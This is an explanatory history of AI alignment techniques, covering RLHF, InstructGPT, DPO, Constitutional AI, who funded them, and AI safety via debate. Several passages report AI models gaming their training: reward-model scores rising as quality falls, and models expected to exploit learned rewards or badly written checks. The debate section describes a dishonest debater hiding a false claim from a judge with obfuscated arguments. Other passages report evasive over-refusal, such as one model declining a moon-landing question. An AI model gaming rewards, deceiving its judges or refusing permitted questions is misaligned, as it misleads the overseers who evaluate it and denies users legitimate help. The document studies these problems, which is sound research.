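$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model would have given it. β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made an answer 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the reward for that answer. The penalty keeps the text fluent and varied, and it keeps the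 model's writing similar to the text used to train the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) had used it to fine-tune sequence-generating models, in one application with rewards based on music theory. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) applied it to chatbots that learned from cues in people's replies, such as whether they sounded pleased. Dialogue researchers had already tried learned rewards. The system in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) predicted whether a conversation had succeeded and asked the user only when the prediction was uncertain.

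A coding error showed that the two parts of the formula, the reward and the penalty, act separately. One night the OpenAI team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, while the penalty still kept the text fluent. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so by morning the model wrote only that kind of text.

### From copied sentences to instructions

About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change GPT-2's style, and people preferred the trained model's vivid descriptions to the original model's 86% of the time. When trained to summarize with 60,000 comparisons, the model copied whole sentences from posts on the discussion site Reddit 71% of the time and from news articles 98% of the time. Labelers preferred these extracts to human-written summaries of the Reddit posts 96% of the time, but they liked the extracts slightly less than the output of a program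 that just copied the first three sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the labeling. Their instructions to labelers penalized mistakes but not copying, and labelers could quickly judge a summary accurate by checking that its text was copied. When choosing among four options, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers less than half the time, compared with 25% by chance. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences, which differed from the researchers'.

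Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put much of their effort into improving the quality of labelers' judgments. They trained labelers on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the least accurate workers. They also sent out comparisons in large batches instead of collecting judgments continuously during training, which made quality easier to check. Labelers now agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

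They also started with supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's usual training to predict text, but on good examples of the task. They then applied reinforcement learning to the resulting model. In the main test, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only supervised fine-tuning. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback, it was about 65%, even after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

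The penalty was essential here too. With a weak penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores went with worse summaries. The Pong-playing agent of 2017 had failed in the same way.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors from Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork supplied the judgments, and training had three steps:

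1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so this collected far more information per prompt than a single choice. The researchers fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the comparisons.
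3. PPO trained the model from the first step against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, with the penalty for drifting. The best version also kept practicing ordinary text prediction, because otherwise it got worse at some standard tests of reading and translation.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

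Safety improved less. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but it wrote about as much without that instruction and more when told to be toxic. During training, the researchers had put helpfulness to the user ahead of avoiding harm. They also acknowledged that the model followed the wishes of a few dozen mostly English-speaking contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and customers from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees.

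### What a university could have paid for

The acknowledgments of the 2019 and 2020 papers name no outside funder, though those of the 2020 paper list 36 contractors by name. OpenAI therefore seems to have funded both projects itself, but a well-funded university group could have done much of the work.

Stiennon and colleagues used the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor to train their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. That would cost $8,000 at the $25 a day that Christiano and colleagues had estimated in 2017. The labeling took "thousands of labeler hours". If that meant 5,000 hours at $20 each, it cost $100,000, roughly what it cost Berkeley's DeepDrive center to support one graduate student for a year. Most professors would have found the combined $108,000 expensive, but a large grant could have covered it. That total excludes failed experiments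 and the researchers' salaries.

InstructGPT's computing was split even more unevenly, with the alignment work using a small fraction of what training the underlying model had used. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of work at a thousand trillion operations per second. The first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, whereas the original training of GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Assuming that a graphics processor of the period sustained 30 trillion operations per second in practice and cost the same $25 a day, the three figures come to about $4,000, $50,000 and $3 million.

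A university could not have built GPT-3 at the time, and OpenAI did not release its parameters, so outside researchers couldn't have retrained it in this way even with the money. They also lacked access to OpenAI's customers, which an ordinary grant could not have bought. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from people using an earlier version, and only about 18% of their requests were the classification and question-answering tasks that dominated public research datasets. When Ouyang and colleagues retrained GPT-3 on two of these datasets, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five.

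### Removing the reinforcement learning

The next major simplification came from Stanford University. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) started from the same reward and penalty that OpenAI had used, and showed with some algebra that neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning is necessary.

The first step is to write down the best possible model for a given reward. For each prompt x, training should make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the model's own answers:

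$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The solution is to take the original model's probabilities and multiply each one by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number Z(x) is the total of these products over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see that this solution is the best one, solve the second formula for r and put the result into the first, which becomes

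$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

Training cannot change the first term. The average of the logarithm in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so the best model matches π* exactly.

This formula was not new. Ziegler and colleagues had used it in 2019 to estimate how much reward their models were missing. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) requires a sum over every text the model could write. The Stanford group avoided the sum by working backward, from the model to the reward:

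$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula for people's preferences depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. That leaves

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

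where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute.

Leaving out Z does not change the predicted preference, as an example with only two possible answers shows. The original model gives answer A 20% of the time and B 80%, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best model then gives A about 65% of the time and B 35%. Working backward from these percentages without Z yields rewards of 0.59 and −0.41. Both are 0.41 too low, but they still differ by exactly 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73% with or without Z.

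Direct preference optimization (DPO) substitutes the model being trained for π* and adjusts it until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the model can start producing meaningless text. The model doesn't have to generate text during training, which removes much of the computation and most of what can go wrong.

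The algebra guarantees that DPO has the same ideal solution as reinforcement learning if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but the two methods may give different results when they learn from a limited set of comparisons. In its basic form, DPO uses comparisons collected in advance, and a fixed set of early comparisons led to the endless volleys in Pong. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO can overfit to preferences in a similar way, and noted a slight decline late in one experiment that might be an example.

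### Stanford's results and whose materials produced them

OpenAI's GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The gap is small, and GPT-4's judgments depended on the wording of the question. In a direct comparison with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness. Human volunteers chose DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it came closer to the human answers. That is reasonable, but it makes the human comparison stronger evidence than the headline figures.

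On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. A test on dialogue was less informative about PPO, because the only available PPO model did no better than the same model before PPO training. The largest model in the paper had about 6 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that DPO can match PPO at this size with much less work, but weaker evidence that it produces better models.

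The acknowledgments list a seed grant from two Stanford programs for research on generative AI in education, computing from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and a grant from the Office of Naval Research. The Navy office had also paid for the 2012 Oregon State work on comparing short clips. One author had a Knight-Hennessy fellowship for graduate students at Stanford, and two were fellows of the Canadian research organization CIFAR. None of this support had AI alignment as its stated purpose. Judging by its number, the Navy grant probably dates from 2020, well before DPO existed.

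The experiments relied on contributions from a much wider set of organizations. Stiennon and colleagues had released the summary comparisons, so OpenAI had already paid for those thousands of hours of labeling. The dialogue test used 170,000 conversations with preference labels from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The models for those two tests, GPT-J and Pythia, came from EleutherAI, a collective of researchers that builds open models. CarperAI, an offshoot of EleutherAI, supplied a version of GPT-J already trained to summarize and software for the PPO comparison.

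The Stanford group could therefore derive DPO without any company's permission, money or computers, but it relied on companies to show that the method worked. The experiments needed preference data that would have cost a professor a large part of a grant, and two companies had released theirs for free. They could have withheld it, as OpenAI withheld GPT-3 itself. The dependence on GPT-4 was less serious, since the human volunteers could have judged more of the summaries, though this would have taken longer.

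### Open projects and rewards that a program can check

DPO soon became a standard part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on text. One of the most fully documented examples is *Tülu 3* (2024), by Nathan Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. They published their data, code and training recipe, which leading companies seldom do. They trained their models with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then what they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

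In that last stage, a program replaces the reward model. It checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct, or whether a reply obeys an instruction such as a word limit, and gives a reward only if the response passes. This is a return to the kind of reward that programmers wrote before Knox and Stone had a human trainer provide it. A confident tone can't raise the score, but a model can still exploit a badly written check.

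The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1, which learned largely from mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for that part of the training because it expected R1 to exploit them. It still used reward models in a later stage to make R1 helpful and harmless, because no program can check whether a reply is tactful or advice is sound.

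Open projects have also become somewhat less dependent on companies. *Tülu 3* started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge many of the answers in its preference data. The Allen Institute used the same three stages of post-training for *Olmo 3*, released in November 2025, but trained the underlying model itself and published its training text.

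## Training on written principles with AI feedback

DeepSeek kept learned reward models for the part of R1's training where no program could check the answer. In Constitutional AI, a language model makes many of the judgments used to train such a reward model, instead of people. A developer writes principles in ordinary language, and the model uses them to criticize, rewrite and compare answers.

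*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) presented the method. The second of the method's two stages began inside a company, Anthropic, but it is doubtful that the first did, even though all 51 authors are listed under Anthropic's name and thank no outside funder.

### How the method works

The process starts with a model that has learned from human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. In the first stage, researchers give the model a request meant to provoke a harmful answer. They then ask it to criticize its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. They repeat this step, drawing again each time, until the model has produced four rewrites.

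In an invented example, a user writes that a neighbor's dog keeps digging up the flower bed, and asks how to get even. The model suggests shoveling the loose soil over the neighbor's fence at night. Under a written principle, the model then has to identify how its answer might harm relations between people. It writes that the neighbor may not know about the digging and that the soil would start a feud. Its revised answer suggests telling the neighbor and putting up a low fence.

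The researchers then take a second model that has had only its initial training on text and fine-tune it on the questions and rewritten answers. They leave out the criticism, so this model learns to give the better answer immediately. They also mix in ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to the same question. Suppose both recommend talking to the neighbor, but answer B adds that wanting revenge is shameful. The researchers give a separate feedback model both answers and a multiple-choice question based on a principle: which answer would a wise and friendly person be more likely to give? They record the probability the model assigns to each letter, say 90% for A and 10% for B.

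The rest of training works as in RLHF, except that the feedback model makes the comparisons instead of people. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 90% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. Bai and colleagues found that using these percentages worked much better than recording only a win for A.

The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before choosing. It then usually gave one answer a probability near 100%. A 99% preference implies a score gap of 4.6 points, and models trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited the percentages to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest gap to 0.4 points.

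People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People also wrote 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful responses, and a language model wrote the other 140,335.

### Anthropic's comparison with human feedback

Crowdworkers talked to pairs of models with up to 52 billion parameters and chose the better reply at each step. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained with AI feedback less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The AI-feedback models also almost never evaded a question.

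However, the test favored the new method. The test's instructions told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that engaged with the question over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The human-feedback models were trained on older judgments, which were collected without that instruction and often rewarded evasion. The two kinds of model also started reinforcement learning from different points, because only the new ones had gone through the rewriting stage. The results show that the whole recipe worked, but not that an AI's judgments are as good as a person's.

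The models' criticisms of their own answers were often inaccurate, and large models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without criticizing it first. Adding more principles made the rewrites more varied but no less harmful. Models trained too much became harsh, or told almost anyone who asked a hostile question that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Earlier work on criticism, rules and generated data

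Bai and colleagues cite three papers on self-criticism and written feedback, and call their methods "very similar" to the first stage of their own. This admission is good evidence that the methods are similar, though some are closer than others.

The oldest example is *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Allen Institute for AI. It revived John McCarthy's 1960 idea of a machine that changes its behavior when given advice. The researchers asked a model questions that the accompanying text didn't answer, such as which of two people had crossed a border illegally, and added a sentence telling it not to rely on stereotypes. The advice barely changed its answers. After a few thousand training examples about religion, the model followed such advice on religion and partly on ethnicity, but hardly at all on gender. The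 Allen Institute and a Microsoft fellowship supported the work. It anticipates only the idea of giving a model ethical principles as text, since it involved no criticism or rewriting of answers.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues at New York University (NYU) came much closer to Anthropic's method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022). They had a person write feedback on each summary and an OpenAI model produce 20 rewrites, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the rewrites most similar to the feedback. Using only 100 pieces of feedback, this produced a model whose summaries evaluators preferred to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. Most of Anthropic's first stage is the same procedure, with the model's own criticism replacing the person's feedback.

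The NYU group had many funders. Open Philanthropy paid for the work of two authors, and fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation supported a third. Another National Science Foundation award, Spain's education ministry and Samsung provided further support, and OpenAI provided free use of its models. This access was essential because only the largest models could use feedback with any regularity. When told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest version 8.7%.

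Two months later, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) described models that criticized and improved their own summaries. All seven authors worked at OpenAI. They trained their models on criticisms that people wrote, whereas Anthropic's models needed only instructions and a few examples.

DeepMind used written rules in a similar way before Anthropic did. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as not giving financial advice. Participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these judgments for any of the rules, and after training Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of such conversations. Anthropic's second stage also scores answers against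 written rules, but uses a language model instead of people to judge them.

It is harder to tell how much Bai and colleagues drew on earlier work on model-written data. They cite a paper, mostly by DeepMind researchers, in which one language model writes attacks on another. They also list two 2022 papers on models that learn from labels or answers they generate, one from Meta and one from Google and the University of Illinois, but don't say what, if anything, they took from these.

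Many of the researchers were in contact, so citations may miss much of what passed between these groups. Ethan Perez co-wrote both the NYU paper and Anthropic's. The NYU group thanked Jeff Wu of OpenAI, Nat McAleese and Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, and Samuel Bowman, who later co-wrote Anthropic's paper. DeepMind's group thanked Anthropic's Deep Ganguli, and Anthropic's group thanked Maja Trebacz, one of Sparrow's four lead authors. The first stage can't be credited to one organization, because the last three of these papers and Anthropic's all appeared within nine months.

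The case for a company origin is stronger for the second stage. In its contribution statement, Anthropic credits the main ideas to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in discussion with Yuntao Bai and Amanda Askell. Researchers at Google later described the paper as the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which is better evidence than Anthropic's own account because Google is a competitor.

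### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic's founders brought expertise from another company, OpenAI. Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine colleagues came from there, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Dario Amodei had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons.

Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it had raised its first $124 million (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other named investors were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research.

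In its next round, in 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million. It had about 40 employees at the time. Anthropic said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Two of his associates, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX collapsed a month before the constitutional AI paper appeared.

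These investors bought shares in the company rather than making research grants, which is why the paper's acknowledgments don't list them. Anthropic announced that their money would go toward making AI systems safer and more steerable, which is closer to alignment than the stated purpose of most grants behind RLHF.

### Tests by Google and on smaller models

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google directly compared AI feedback with human feedback, which Anthropic had not done. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), they trained otherwise similar models on human or AI preferences and had people evaluate the results. For summaries, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to one with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model to that same baseline 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The difference between AI and human feedback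 was not statistically significant in either task.

On potentially harmful conversations, evaluators rated 88% of replies from the model trained with AI feedback harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for supervised fine-tuning alone. They rated each reply separately as harmless or harmful, so evasive replies should not have been marked down, which makes the result more convincing than Anthropic's on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

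The AI judge tended to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had it judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also had the judge score answers directly during training, without a reward model. This worked at least as well and avoids relying on a reward model trained only on early behavior.

Google's study tested AI feedback in general, without a constitution. Researchers outside Anthropic who tried its fuller method on small open-weight models got mixed results. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied it to Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The success rate of attacks fell by 40.8%, but helpfulness scores fell by 9.8% and the final model showed signs of collapse, a breakdown that can occur when a model is trained on its own poor output.

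*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested only the criticism and rewriting steps. Models based on Llama removed the most harm, while Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 often failed to detect any harm to remove. Llama 3.1 sometimes detected it but only added a warning to the harmful content instead of removing it. NYU and OpenAI had also found that small models made poor use of criticism. Anyone can now try the method without a company's permission, but it depends on a model good enough to judge its own responses.

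### Principles written by the public

Bai and colleagues said they had chosen their principles ad hoc, and thought a wider group should rewrite them. Huang, Liao and colleagues tried this with 1,002 American adults in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Their team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organization that works on public participation in technology. The paper's acknowledgments list no grants.

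Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, leaving 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. It scored each proposal by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, overstates its objection that this process amounts to a kind of majority rule, because a statement with majority support can still score too low. If everyone in a group containing two thirds of the participants supports a statement, but only 40% of the smaller group does, overall support is 80%. The score is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, far below the cutoff of about 0.72. However, the scoring doesn't protect a minority too small to form its own group, and the researchers had already excluded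 people unfamiliar with generative AI.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, and the two did equally well on language and mathematics tests. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. It also explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused to answer.

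None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how well such models follow any specific principle. The experiment also needed Anthropic's cooperation, because both models were built on the same underlying model as one of the company's commercial products. Public institutions can now train their own models on written principles. The Swiss AI Initiative, an academic program, aligned its Apertus model to principles based on Swiss constitutional values, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026).

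### Longer constitutions and OpenAI's specifications

Anthropic has used the method for all its Claude models, but the constitution has changed greatly. *Living constitutions* (2026) reports that the original had fewer than 350 words. The 2023 version, for the first public Claude, borrowed from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The 2026 version, *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, lists several Claude models among its authors and is more than 35,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process).

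The new document mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, but it keeps a few absolute bans, such as on helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that Anthropic uses the document to generate training data and to rank responses. On its *Claude's Constitution* web page, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and lets anyone reuse the text.

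A written constitution is easier to inspect than thousands of contractors' choices, but only if the company publishes it. Willison (2026) writes in *Claude's new constitution* that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of its constitution in late 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training, and published it in January 2026.

OpenAI also trains models on written rules. In 2024 its researcher Tong Mu and co-authors described rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks whether short statements about a reply are true, such as that a refusal is judgmental, and the results count toward the reward. Later that year Melody Guan and co-authors introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of OpenAI's safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. Anthropic's 2022 method used principles to produce examples and rewards,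 and did not require the model to learn the principles themselves.

Researchers now combine the companies' approaches. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained a model on documents describing a constitution. It then had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b answer questions with the constitution in the prompt, and trained on those answers with the constitution removed. In the final reinforcement learning stage, a Claude model judged each answer against the constitution and supplied the reward.

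## Debate between AI systems

RLHF and Constitutional AI both need a judge, human or machine, who can tell a better answer from a worse one. Judges are less likely to manage this as AI systems take on harder work. A person may approve a long program with a subtle security hole, and a second model may miss the hole too. Debate is a proposal for such cases. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and training rewards the winner.

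Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the year after Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the paper on human comparisons. The three researchers write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification, a related idea in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones for the AI system to answer.

### The rules and the bet behind them

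Debate is a zero-sum game in which both systems see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks the system that said the most useful true thing.

Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but can now decide. Each debater raised only the objection most likely to win, so nobody had to list every argument for and against each place.

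The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system that practices debating a copy of itself should learn that honest answers win debates. After training, the system can answer without holding a debate. People don't have to judge every training debate, since a reward model can learn to predict their verdicts, as in RLHF.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

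Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, it can handle the larger class NP. If it watches two perfect debaters, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Even a computer with only 100 bits of memory could run for about 10³⁰ steps without repeating itself, because its memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

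The judge can follow the debate because the debaters halve their disagreement in every round. For example, Alice might claim that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

1. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to split it. She claims four primes below 8, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false.
2. Bob picks the second range. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
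3. Bob picks 12 to 15. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15.
4. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say which number is prime. She says 15. The judge checks that single number, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob.

If a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Bob can always point to an error. If Alice had given the correct total, six, she could have given correct counts in every round. A debate over the number of primes among all numbers of up to 100 digits would take only about 332 rounds.

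The same procedure works for any computation with limited memory. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100 rounds. Debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, however, because a computer could work through all the possible debates one after another, reusing the same memory.

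This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it only an analogy, and the assumption of unlimited computing power later caused serious problems.

### Six pixels of a digit

The 2018 paper's only experiment with measured results used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

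Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose misleading pixels. When the dishonest debater had to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of games with six pixels revealed and 85.2% with four.

These percentages overstate how much debate helped, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it only compared the two that the debaters had named. In a second version, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, which is closer to the judge's original task. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the games with six pixels and 59.7% with four, so debate improved on the judge alone by 15 and 11.5 percentage points instead of 29.5 and 37. The debaters were also search programs that tried 10,000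 continuations before each move, so the experiment didn't show that a system could learn to debate.

### A textbook at the end of the trail

For the theory behind debate, Irving and colleagues cite only Michael Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*, a standard textbook. The theorem they use from it comes from work by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1973. In 1981 Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra, both at IBM, and Dexter Kozen published a theory of "alternating" computation, which switches between steps where one good choice is enough, like Alice's moves in a debate, and steps where every choice has to succeed, like Bob's.

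A few years later, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, at MIT and the University of Toronto, described interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a single powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute then proved that interactive proofs, too, can decide every problem in PSPACE. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied two provers who compete to convince a verifier, a setup very close to debate.

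None of these papers appears in the 2018 reference list, but Irving's later papers cite some of them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites Shamir, and Feige and Kilian, and explains why debate needs two provers. The strongest theorems about single provers fail when the computation consults a black box, something that returns answers but can't be inspected. Human judgment is such a black box, and competition between provers avoids this problem. The 1981 theory of alternation is therefore a closer precursor to debate than Shamir's theorem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) credits Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer with introducing the question "with different terminology".

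The 2018 paper's citations for the theory lead to a textbook. Textbooks don't record who paid for each theorem, so any public grants behind the original proofs are missing from the citation trail, just as the Air Force's reinforcement learning project is missing from the 2017 paper. Later debate papers name some of the researchers behind the theory, who worked at universities, a research institute and a company, but not their funders. The 2018 paper names no funder for itself. Its authors all worked at OpenAI, then still a donor-funded nonprofit, and they credit discussions at a retreat run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford.

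### Arguments that nobody can check

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in debate experiments at OpenAI. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts so that one part must be wrong but nobody can tell which.

For example, let x be the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but Bob has to identify which one, and he can't do that without factoring x. In the 2018 theorem Bob would win because he has unlimited computing power, which a real system doesn't have.

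Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who all worked at Google DeepMind, offered a first reply. In their version, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps a person could check, and Bob disputes one. The honest debater then needs only a realistic amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and people judge only the disputed step. Suppose Alice reviews the research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because it has a clear flaw. She has to estimate what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

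The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument, as long as the conclusion isn't too sensitive to small changes in those judgments. At a sensitivity of 1, where a small shift in people's judgments moves the result by no more than the same amount, the formula in the proof still gives about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Such numbers aren't kept small in proofs of this kind, so a practical version might need far fewer. The bigger drawback is that Alice has to produce the complete argument, whereas the original debate needed only one path through it.

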